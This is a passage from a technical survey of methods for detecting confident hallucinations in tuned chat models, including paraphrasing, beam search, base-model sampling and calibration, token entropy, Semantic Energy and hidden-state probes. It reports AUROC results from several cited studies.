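A user can also reword the question instead of making each token less predictable. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that models often answer a question correctly under one wording after failing under another, so samples from several wordings should disagree more often than samples from one.

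Tong and colleagues turned this into a check. They had a model write three paraphrases of each question, discarded any that strayed too far from the original or nearly duplicated another, and drew eight answers to each at T = 0.8. They grouped the answers with a new method that combines exact matches, embedding similarity and an entailment model. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with and without the passage. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy.

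| Questions | Model | Original question, standard grouping | Paraphrases, standard grouping | Original question, new grouping | Paraphrases, new grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage | Llama-3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passage | Llama-3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without passage | Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
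| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

With the standard grouping, paraphrasing helped in three cases and hurt in three. With the new grouping, it produced clear gains only for Qwen3-14B, of 0.05 on each of the two sets without passages. Without paraphrasing, the new grouping improved all six scores, by 0.02 to 0.17. Changing how the check compares answers therefore helped more than drawing answers from a wider range of prompts.

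Paraphrasing the question may help little because it can also change the answer to a question that the model usually gets right. The sampled answers then disagree more on these questions as well as on those the model usually gets wrong, as they do at a high temperature.

### Asking for several answers at once

A chat model can also write several different answers in a single reply. Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, asks for a set of answers with a probability for each. Liu cites the method as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity through prompting alone. In story experiments by Springer and colleagues, asking for several stories at once didn't raise diversity to the base models' level, but for Llama 3 it stopped diversity from falling as model size increased.

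Both results are about diversity, and Liu did not test Verbalized Sampling as an error detector. It can't simply replace repeated sampling in a consistency check. A model asked for three possible capitals of France has to write two wrong ones, so the number of different answers doesn't measure its uncertainty. The check would have to use the probabilities the model writes next to its answers. If the model gives Paris 99% as the capital of France and Sydney 60% as the capital of Australia, the check works. If tuning has taught it to sound sure of everything, it may write 95% next to both, and the check can't tell the right answer from the wrong one.

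### Searching for alternative answers

Random sampling often draws the same short answer repeatedly. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of ten samples were duplicates when answers were short. They tested a base model, Gemma 3 4B, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, so tuning isn't the only cause of repetition.

They replace random sampling with beam search. At each step, the software extends every partial answer it is holding, then keeps the M most probable results, so it ends with M different texts and the probability of each. The check then scores the answer under test by

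U = Σ_i w_i (1 − s_i)

where s_i is the similarity between that answer and the i-th text, from 0 to 1, and w_i is the text's probability divided by the total for all M texts. Without these weights, the check would treat a one-in-a-million alternative as seriously as a likely one.

In the power-sharpening example, Sydney has 87% of the probability. If its similarity to the other two cities is 0, beam search gives U = 0.13 every time. An estimate from ten random samples is 0 on 24% of attempts and typically misses the true value by about 0.11.

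Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has a smaller expected squared error than M random samples whenever the combined probability of its texts exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 84% for M = 10. Their base model met this condition on 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions, and on 30% to 40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. Beam search can also have the smaller error when the condition fails. Chat models probably meet the condition more often than base models on short answers because their probability is more concentrated.

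The researchers also report consistent gains in error detection on six sets of questions, two of them multiple-choice. They limited answers to 20 tokens, so the gains may not extend to longer ones, where the M most probable texts could all be wordings of the same answer.

Beam search is especially promising when a model is nearly certain of both its right and wrong answers. In the example where tuning squared the odds twice, the wrong answers have a share of 99.6%. A user would need 178 random samples for an even chance of seeing an alternative, and the simple check's AUROC would still be only 0.75. Beam search finds the alternative and its probability in one run. But it reports the tuned model's probabilities, so it can't recover the reference model's uncertainty. If tuning with β = 0.1 leaves the wrong answer Sydney at 99.98%, its score is 0.0002, far below the 0.02 of a right answer that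 the model gives 98% of the time.

Other methods look for differences in meaning directly. In *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation*, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) developed one specifically for estimating uncertainty. They point out that nucleus sampling doesn't explicitly encourage answers with different meanings. Pawar and colleagues caution that such methods may offer little evidence when a model keeps returning to the same wrong meaning.

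### Sampling settings behind an API

Anyone who runs an open model can choose any temperature and search method. Users of a proprietary model normally reach it through an API and can change only the settings that the developer exposes.

Limited access to token probabilities is one such restriction. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the five most likely tokens at each step, but it returned only one. Beam search needs several candidate tokens per step and a way to continue the text from each.

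Raising the temperature also doesn't change the probabilities that an API returns. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a popular program for running models, typically calculate them at a temperature of 1, whatever the sampling temperature. For a multiple-choice question, a user who receives the probability of every option letter can therefore calculate the probabilities at any other temperature without drawing new samples. For longer answers, the user has to sample again at each temperature and pay for every answer.

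## Sampling from the base model instead

Raising the temperature can't restore uncertainty that tuning removed unevenly across questions. If the developer has published the base model, a user can avoid this problem by having the chat model answer and using samples from the base model to judge the answer.

### The procedure

1. Take the chat model's answer at temperature 0.
2. Put the same question to the base model after a few worked examples, each a question followed by a short answer, so that the base model continues with a short answer of its own.
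3. Draw ten answers from the base model at temperature 1.
4. Group them by meaning, as for semantic entropy.
5. Score the chat model's answer by the share of base samples that match it. A low score marks the answer as suspect.

On the question about Australia's capital, the chat model outputs Sydney in all ten samples, so an ordinary consistency check gives Sydney a score of 1. The base model outputs Sydney five times, Canberra three times and Melbourne twice, which lowers Sydney's score to 0.5.

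Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the base model answers Sydney half the time, the score lands between 0.4 and 0.6 in about two runs out of three. But ten samples are enough to separate Sydney from an answer the base model gives 98% of the time. A rule that flags any score below 0.9 would flag Sydney in 99% of runs and the other answer in under 2%. Sampling the tuned model couldn't separate these two questions at any temperature, because tuning had ranked them in the wrong order.

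The procedure needs about as many generations as an ordinary check, but the user has to run two models.

### The base model's uncertainty about its own answers

Most comparisons of base and chat models don't measure how well base samples would reveal the chat model's errors. For instance, the AUROCs that Huang and colleagues report for semantic entropy on base and chat models each measure how well a model's samples reveal errors in that model's own answers.

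The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the base model answers Canberra in all ten samples and the chat model answers Sydney. The base model's semantic entropy is 0, which looks like a reason to trust the chat model's answer. But the share of base samples that match Sydney is also 0, which is the strongest warning that measure can give.

### What has to hold

For sampling from the base model to detect hallucinations, the base model's samples must vary most on the questions that the chat model gets wrong, its answers must be in a form that allows a comparison, and tuning must not have given the chat model knowledge that the base model lacks. The table shows what happens when each condition holds or fails. In every row, the chat model repeats its answer in all ten of its own samples.

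| Case | Chat model's answer | Base model's ten samples | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning hardened a guess | Sydney | 5 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 2 Melbourne | 0.5 | Error flagged |
| Both models know the fact | Canberra | 10 Canberra | 1 | Right answer trusted |
| Both models share a misconception | Sydney | 10 Sydney | 1 | Error missed |
| Tuning taught the fact | Canberra | 5 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 2 Melbourne | 0.3 | False alarm |
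| The base model rambles | Canberra | 3 Canberra, 7 off the subject | 0.3 | False alarm |

If the five cases were equally common, the AUROC would be 0.25. That is worse than the 0.5 that the chat model's own unanimous samples would give, because the two false alarms score lower than the real error. With only the first three cases, the AUROC would be 0.75. Whether the procedure is worth using therefore depends on how often tuning teaches new facts and how often the base model rambles, and nobody has measured either for this purpose.

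### A misconception learned in pre-training

Llama-3-8B-Instruct probably got its wrong answer to the bus-seat question, Rosa Parks, from its pre-training text, and the base model learned from the same text. If nine of ten answers sampled from the base model are also Rosa Parks, the wrong answer gets a consistency score of 0.9.

The check would perform worse if tuning corrected the misconception. The chat model would then give the right answer, Claudette Colvin, but that answer would score about 0.1 and the check would flag it.

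Shared misconceptions seem to cause only a minority of repeated errors, but that finding comes from comparing models from different developers. A chat model and its base version were pre-trained on the same text, so they should share more misconceptions than two unrelated models.

### Facts and skills learned in tuning

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, analyzed the use of a base model's confidence to score its chat version's answers. When the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence applies to its own choice. Because tuning usually improves accuracy, this confidence tends to be too low for the chat model's choice. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the chat model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%. Even if the base model's confidence is perfectly calibrated,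 it understates the chat model's accuracy over all questions by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 6 percentage points.

In this example, the average shortfall comes entirely from the 20% of questions where the models disagree. It would be harmless if it were the same on every question. Instead, a procedure based on base samples gives its lowest scores to the answers in this 20%, and most of those answers are right.

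How much tuning helps probably depends on the task. Training with checkable rewards teaches a model to work through math problems, which a base model does poorly when given only the question. The gain is less clear for recall of obscure facts, and Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures for base and chat models contradict each other.

### A base model that rambles

In Liu's test, ten samples from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into 9.26 groups on average. The largest group could therefore hold at most 1.74 samples on average, so no answer could score much above 0.17 on a typical question. The scores would hardly differ between questions the model can answer reliably and those it can't.

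Liu's grouping by letter overlap exaggerates the problem, and worked examples should reduce it by fixing the length and form of the answers. A user could also drop the samples that don't answer the question. In the last row of the table, the three remaining answers are all Canberra, so the score rises from 0.3 to 1. But this requires another model to decide what counts as an answer, and three samples make a poor estimate.

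The comparison can also fail, because the grouping model may separate "Canberra" from a longer answer that adds a detail, as it did with the BSkyB dates. A chat model tends to add such details, so the user should shorten its answer to the name before comparing.

If the developer has published the instruction-tuned (SFT) model from before preference tuning, a user could sample from that instead. It answers questions readily, and it is the reference model that preference tuning started from. But it is already overconfident, so using it would avoid only part of the overconfidence found in the final model. Luo and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. The error was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

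### Borrowing the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions

Luo and colleagues used the base model's probabilities for the option letters on unlabelled questions, without sampling from it. They looked for the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

Questions on which the models disagree distort this fit. Suppose there are two options, and the base model gives Canberra 70% while the chat model gives Sydney 99%. No temperature can reverse the chat model's order, so the closest it can get to the base model is an even split, which takes an infinite temperature. Such questions raise the overall temperature until the chat model is less confident than it should be. Luo and colleagues' method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. They state the infinite-temperature result for any number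 of options, as long as the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an even share, but with three or more options the best temperature can be finite, for instance when both models rule out Melbourne.

DACA cut the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Fitting the temperature on a small set of labelled answers gave 9.7%. The method also worked on GPT-4o, whose base version is not public, with small base models from other developers as the reference:

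| Base model used as reference | GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.0% |

This helps users of closed models, but it suggests that DACA doesn't depend on question-specific information from the base model. An 8-billion-parameter model from another company can't provide much information about which questions GPT-4o gets wrong. It can indicate how confident a model should be on average, which is enough to set a single temperature.

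A single temperature also leaves the questions in nearly the same order of confidence, so it can barely change the AUROC. Luo and colleagues show that accuracy improves among answers whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, but fewer answers pass that threshold after recalibration, so some improvement would appear even if the ranking stayed the same.

### Scoring the chat model's text with the base model

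Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, come closer to the procedure, because they use the base model to judge each answer separately. They feed the chat model's answer to the base model and average the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

c = (1/L) Σ_t P_base(y_t | question, earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer and y_t is the token at position t. This takes one pass through the base model and no sampling.

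Averaging probabilities over a whole answer dilutes the tokens that matter. Suppose the chat model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." in seven tokens, and the base model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5. If that probability were 0.98 instead, the average would be only about 0.07 higher, but the share of matching samples would rise from about 0.5 to about 0.98. For an answer of one or two tokens, the two methods give nearly the same result, and a single pass gives the probability without sampling noise.

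The researchers tested three chat models on five sets of questions. The table shows their results on TriviaQA. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

| Chat model | Its own probabilities: calibration error / Brier | Its own, rescaled with labelled answers | Base model's probabilities |
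|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.031 / 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.112 / 0.179 |
| Olmo2-7B-Instruct | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.029 / 0.194 | 0.027 / 0.195 |

The base model's probabilities are much better calibrated than the chat model's, and getting them required no labeled answers. The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On Natural Questions, the calibration error with the base model was still 0.23 to 0.32.

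The main results don't include an AUROC, but the Brier score gives some indication, since it reflects both calibration and how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When two methods are equally well calibrated, the one with the lower Brier score separates better. On TriviaQA, the base model's probabilities and the chat model's rescaled ones have almost the same calibration error and Brier score, so the base model seems to separate right from wrong about as well as the chat model. On MMLU, there are signs that the base model separates them better. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both methods had a calibration error below 0.04, but the Brier score was 0.147 with the base model and 0.202 with the rescaled probabilities.

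The researchers also compared their method with semantic entropy, which had a calibration error of 0.19 to 0.36 on TriviaQA. This comparison is weak evidence of how well semantic entropy detects hallucinations. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so they had to map it to a range from 0 to 1, and the calibration error depends on the mapping.

To avoid a separate pass through the base model, they trained a linear map from the chat model's last internal state to the base model's, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. This gave an average calibration error of 0.186 over all models and question sets, compared with 0.164 when they ran the base model itself. At least some of the base model's confidence can therefore be recovered from the chat model's internal state, although fitting the map still requires the base model.

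### The AUROC of base probabilities on reasoning models

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) took answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and scored them with the probabilities of the matching base models, once over the whole response and once without the chain of reasoning. For comparison, they also scored each answer by the share of 100 further samples from the reasoning model that agreed with it. The table gives the AUROC, a figure the other calibration studies leave out, averaged over the five models.

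| Questions | Base model, answer without reasoning | Base model, whole response | Reasoning model's own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.490 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath (math in eight languages) | 0.544 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.397 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.504 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.480 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

The base models' probabilities were useless or misleading, while the ordinary consistency check worked well. Over whole responses, the base models tended to give higher probabilities to wrong responses than to right ones. This may be because reasoning models repeat themselves when a problem is hard, and repeated text is easy to predict. Zollo and colleagues didn't test this. Their own explanation is that long reasoning is too unlike the text the base models learned from.

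The math results also illustrate the problem of skills learned in tuning. On GSM8K the reasoning models were right 81% to 95% of the time, but the base models' probabilities, computed without the reasoning, had a calibration error of 0.81. Overconfidence can't produce an error that large when at least 81% of the answers are right, so the base models must have given very low probabilities to most of the right answers.

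These results count against scoring long reasoning with a base model, but they count less against sampling from one. A base model that was given worked examples and wrote its own short answers would never have to score unfamiliar text. The study's prompt told the models to reason step by step, so the base model may have assigned a low probability to any answer that came straight after the prompt without reasoning, whatever its content. The TriviaQA result is harder to explain, since the questions are about simple facts and the earlier Brier scores looked respectable there. The difference may be that the chat models in that earlier test answered without long reasoning.

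### Samples from a second model

None of these three calibration studies scored a chat model's answers by the share of its base model's samples that match them, so they report no AUROC for this procedure. The closest method is in *Verify when Uncertain* (2025). It draws several answers from the model under test and several from a second model, the verifier, then uses an entailment model to score pairwise agreement among the first model's answers and between the two models' answers. A detector can use both sets of scores. If the first model gives the same answer in every sample, only the scores between the two models can still signal an error.

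The method works with any verifier, and a chat model's own base version may be a poor choice. In their earlier study of self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answers. A larger verifier from a different model series helped most, whereas a base version is the same size as its chat version and comes from the same series. However, a larger model from another series mainly tests whether the answer is right according to what that model has learned, while the base version can show whether the chat model was uncertain before tuning.

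*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores one fixed answer by how improbable it is under a second model. The paper notes that this signal complements a model's consistency with itself, and it doesn't claim that its method always beats consistency checks. The same applies to base samples. A user could combine them with the chat model's own samples, giving the base samples the most weight when the chat model's answers all agree.

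### Base samples as training targets

Running the base model for every question takes a lot of compute, so a developer might instead use it only to train a detector that needs less. Liu describes a method by Schuster and colleagues (2026) that trains a small network to predict, from a single pass, how much a model's repeated answers would vary. The network's training target is zero uncertainty whenever the model keeps giving the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Liu suggests taking the targets from base models instead, but only as an idea for others to try.

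This would take little compute with Zollo and colleagues' main method, which trains a predictor on as few as two answers per question and records only whether they agree. A single result is very noisy. But averaging the results over questions that the predictor scores the same gives an unbiased estimate of their average probability of agreement, so pooling many questions makes up for the noise.

Their proof allows the second answer to come from a different sampling distribution than the first. They used this only to sample the chat model at temperature 0.6 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second. But the second answer could also come from the base model, which would require one base sample per training question and none after training. The predictor would then estimate the share of base samples that match the chat model's answer. It would have all the failures of that score, including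 the false alarms on facts learned in tuning.

### Which models have a published base version

Anyone can use the procedure on an open model whose developer also published the base weights. Researchers have worked with the base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both released in 2025. The developers of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also published copies from intermediate training stages, as did the developers of Apertus 1.5 in 2026. A developer can publish a chat model's weights without the base version, so users have to check each model.

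Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models available only through an API typically have no accessible pre-trained version. A user of such a model could sample from another developer's base model instead. Luo and colleagues used probabilities from another developer's base model for GPT-4o, which worked for setting a single temperature. But a small open base model used to judge individual answers would flag many facts that the larger model has learned and it hasn't.

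## Signals that remain when all the samples agree

Ten samples from a chat model often miss an alternative that the model rarely picks. A user who lacks a suitable base model but runs the chat model themselves can read the probabilities behind these samples directly, along with the logits and internal states that produce them. Some of these signals still separate right answers from wrong ones when every sample agrees, usually by a modest margin.

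### What ten matching samples leave out

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers Sydney 95% of the time and Canberra otherwise. All ten samples will be Sydney with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the semantic entropy computed from them will then be 0. If a single token decides between the two cities, that token's probabilities show the 5% probability of Canberra in any one answer.

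| Probability of the favorite answer | Chance that ten samples all agree | Entropy of the deciding token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

If a model gives a wrong answer to one question 95% of the time and a right answer to another 99.9% of the time, and we draw ten samples per question, all ten agree on both questions in 59% of runs. Token entropy is higher for the wrong answer in every run.

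In real answers, token entropy also includes choices of wording. In the three-token answer "It's Sydney.", a 5% probability of another city adds 0.07 nats to the average entropy per token, while an even choice between "It's" and "That's" adds 0.23. An answer with little doubt about the city but several likely phrasings can therefore have higher average entropy than one with more doubt about the city.

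The remaining probability can also fall on tokens that aren't sensible alternatives. Huang and colleagues examined the tokens ranked second to fifth when chat models made confident errors. In Mistral-7B, 27% of them were word fragments or punctuation, and in Qwen3-8B, 39% were single characters. In Mistral-7B, the right answer's first token trailed the winning token by an average of 9.79 logits, or odds of about 18,000 to 1. So the remaining probability may show that the model is unsure without indicating the right answer.

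Token entropy can't undo the effects of tuning either, because, like beam search, it uses the tuned model's probabilities. A wrong answer that tuning has pushed to a probability of 99.98% still looks safer than a right one at 98%.

### Token entropy on TruthfulQA

Liu compared token entropy with semantic entropy on all 790 TruthfulQA questions. Liu averaged token entropy over the tokens of one answer generated at temperature 0, and computed semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1, grouped by letter overlap. A small language model labeled 55% of the answers correct. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

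| Questions | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten samples in one group (40% of questions) | 0.603 | 0.500 |
| Samples in several groups | 0.587 | 0.572 |
| All questions | 0.599 | 0.548 |

The 0.500 is inevitable because every question in that row has a semantic entropy of 0, which makes every comparison a tie. The 0.603 means that a wrong answer has higher token entropy than a right one in only about 60% of comparisons.

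Semantic entropy was also weak on the questions where the samples differed, scoring 0.572. If the model had varied its answers on every question and semantic entropy had kept that score, it would still have trailed token entropy. Much of the poor detection on TruthfulQA therefore has a cause other than matching samples, probably that the test targets misconceptions.

A version of SelfCheckGPT that compared embeddings of five samples scored 0.588 over all questions, which was not significantly different from token entropy's score (p = 0.65). Embedding similarity is continuous, so it can still rank questions whose samples all fall into one group. Token entropy's main advantage over this check is that it needs one answer instead of six.

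Token entropy's score varies with the grading method and the model. Grading the answers by word overlap instead of with a language model lowered it from 0.599 to 0.571. In a separate comparison, it was 0.62 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and 0.49 for Qwen3-14B, which appears to be the model in the main test. The language model's grades agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time, so some of the noise comes from the labels.

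The signal was also reversed in 12 of the 24 question categories that Liu analyzed, with right answers tending to have higher entropy than wrong ones. The average score in those categories was 0.395, compared with 0.658 in the other 12. Each category had only about 14 questions, so chance could produce many of these reversals, and the confidence interval around 0.395 just includes 0.5.

Sampling scored higher in another of Liu's tests, but the comparison is indirect. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, with answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral-7B-Instruct, semantic entropy scored 0.639 when an entailment model grouped the answers. Token entropy scored 0.599 in the main test, but Liu gives no token entropy score for these longer answers.

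### Semantic Energy

Semantic Energy, a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues, groups answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but scores the groups with logits, the raw numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. In physics, a Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The softmax gives a token with logit z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so the token's energy is −z. The method combines these energies within each group.

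The logits contain information that the probabilities don't. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Logits of 15 and 12 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and so do logits of 5 and 2, because the softmax depends only on the difference between them. If all ten samples fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0 in both cases. The more likely token's energy is −15 in the first case and −5 in the second, so Semantic Energy can distinguish the two cases.

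The overall level of the logits doesn't have to track whether an answer is right. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and standard language-model training uses only the probabilities. Any useful difference in level between right and wrong answers would be a by-product of training, so only tests can show whether it exists.

According to Liu, Semantic Energy improves on semantic entropy's AUROC by about 13% when all samples fall into one group. Liu reads this as a rise from 0.500 to about 0.565, slightly below token entropy's 0.603. If the 13% means percentage points, Semantic Energy would score 0.63, slightly above token entropy. The two methods have not been tested on the same questions, so neither reading shows which is better.

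Liu also argues, incorrectly, that all logit-based signals must rank questions identically when there is only one group. Semantic Energy depends on the level of the logits, while token entropy doesn't. Even two signals computed from the same probabilities can disagree. A token with probability 0.60 and one rival at 0.40 has an entropy of 0.67. A token with probability 0.62 and 38 rivals at 0.01 each has an entropy of 2.05. The second token is more probable but has about three times the entropy.

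### Answers with at least 95% confidence

For two chat models, Huang and colleagues also tested other signals on the 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers on which agreement among samples had scored barely above chance. The best was final-layer entropy, which is the same as token entropy because a model's last layer produces the ordinary next-token probabilities.

| Signal | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
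|---|---|---|
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Layer at which the model settles on its token | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |

The average token probability did almost as well as the entropy and is easier to obtain, because it requires only the probability of each token the model wrote.

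Selecting confident answers moves the score for agreement toward 0.5, because the model usually repeats these answers across samples whether they are right or wrong. It also limits the probabilities to between 0.95 and 1, which probably lowers the scores for entropy and average probability.

The way errors were selected may also have put sampling, but not the other methods, at a disadvantage. For their analysis of the layers, Huang and colleagues kept only confident errors that recurred across at least five samples. If the detection test used the same errors, sampling had to detect errors that were chosen for varying little, while the correct answers were not filtered this way.

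The better scores still translate into modest gains. To catch 95% of the confident errors, a threshold on final-layer entropy would also flag 85% of the right answers for Mistral-7B and 76% for Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues also tried withholding the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy:

| Model | Accuracy with no answers withheld | Accuracy after withholding 20% by entropy | Accuracy if a perfect detector chose the 20% |
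|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 77.7% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 79.3% | 92% |

The last column is calculated from the first. By the same calculation, the entropy rule removed about 30% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 37% of Qwen3-8B's, while withholding answers at random would have removed 20%.

Entropy had no advantage over agreement among samples when the limit on false alarms was strict. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct where each method had to keep at least 97% of the right answers, an entropy threshold removed 4.8% of the confident errors and agreement among ten samples removed 6.8%.

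### Reading the hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that a model computes for each token at each layer. The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's hidden state, so earlier layers may contain information that never reaches the output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether an answer is right. The simplest kind computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and the weights w and bias b are learned from answers already marked right or wrong.

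Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token of each answer. They tested it on self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. The table gives AUROCs on SciQ, including those for a probe trained on TriviaQA instead.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Answer probability | Probe | Probe plus a second model's states | Probe trained on TriviaQA |
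|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The probes clearly did best. Answer probability did much worse here than semantic entropy does on ordinary errors, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was worse than chance. This is partly because the errors in the test were selected to recur in every sample, and such errors tend to have high probabilities, while the right answers didn't have to recur. The probes were trained on the same selected mix, so they could learn to correct for this difference.

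To add a second model, Tan and colleagues gave it the first model's answer and trained another probe on its hidden states. The final score is

(1 − λ) s_M + λ s_V

where s_M and s_V are the two probes' scores and λ is whichever weight works best on held-out questions. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors, the best λ was 0.85 when the second model was Llama-3.1-70B and 1 when it was Qwen2.5-72B. A weight of 1 ignores the first model's hidden states completely. The gain from a large second model therefore comes mostly from its own knowledge of the answer, which it would have however the first model's developers had tuned it.

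Huang and colleagues tested whether preference tuning erases the information that probes use. They trained probes at four depths to separate confident errors from confident right answers, before and after ten passes of DPO over the same preference data. The AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 before DPO and from 0.74 to 0.80 after. If that result is sound, heavy preference tuning left the hidden states about as informative as before, even though it made the model more confident in its errors.

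The test reportedly used 2,000 confident errors per model, but the paper lists only 1,615 for the starting model on the full set of questions, so the sample sizes are in doubt. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't cover the whole path from base model to chat model.

### Unanimous answers to financial questions

Wang's study of financial questions gives a cleaner test because it compares right and wrong answers only where all eight samples matched the greedy answer. Agreement therefore scores exactly 0.5 on this group. The probe is a linear classifier on the hidden states two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the answer's tokens. Wang compared it with signals from the model's output, namely three scores based on token probabilities and the model's true-or-false rating of its own answer.

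| Model | Unanimous answers tested | Of these, wrong | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,503 | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,085 | 329 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,141 | 861 | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe scored 0.13 to 0.15 higher than the best output signal for all three models. Its lead was largest on calculation errors and sign errors, where it scored 0.70 to 0.81 and a classifier combining all the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61.

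The probe that reads the hidden state before the model writes anything did nearly as well. Its score can't depend on the particular wrong answer, so it probably detects the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Surface features of the text can contribute to its score. In a pilot on 800 questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still scored 0.625. Wang therefore recommends comparing the probe's scores with about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

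That may also be why the probes transferred badly. Probes trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 and usually did worse than the output signals. Even probes trained and tested on TAT-QA had a less certain advantage. Each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous wrong answers there, and for two of the three models the confidence interval for the probe's lead included zero.

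The study also shows how much the repeated errors affect an ordinary consistency check. The table covers all FinQA answers, including those where the samples disagreed.

| Model | Wrong answers on which all samples agree | AUROC of agreement | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 0.724 | 0.776 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 0.651 | 0.786 |

Agreement became a worse detector as the share of repeated errors rose, while the probe's performance barely changed. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but their order fits the earlier calculation that overall AUROC depends on that share. For Llama-3.1-8B, replacing sampling with a probe would have made detection worse.

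Wang also estimated what share of the errors a human reviewer would catch by checking the 20% of answers that each signal ranked as most suspect. With the probe, the reviewer would catch 40% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous wrong answers, 26% of Llama's and 33% of Gemma's. With the model's own true-or-false verdict, the reviewer would catch 23%, 7% and 22%, respectively.

### Answer length and reasoning mode

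Response length, a much simpler signal than token entropy, was better at detecting errors on math problems. Liu tested Qwen3-14B on 500 GSM8K problems, of which it solved 84.4%. Length detected errors with an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.724 for the best entropy measure, the highest token entropy in the response. Adding entropy to length gave no meaningful improvement. When the model answered only the half of the problems judged least likely to be wrong, accuracy was 96.0% using length and 93.2% using entropy.

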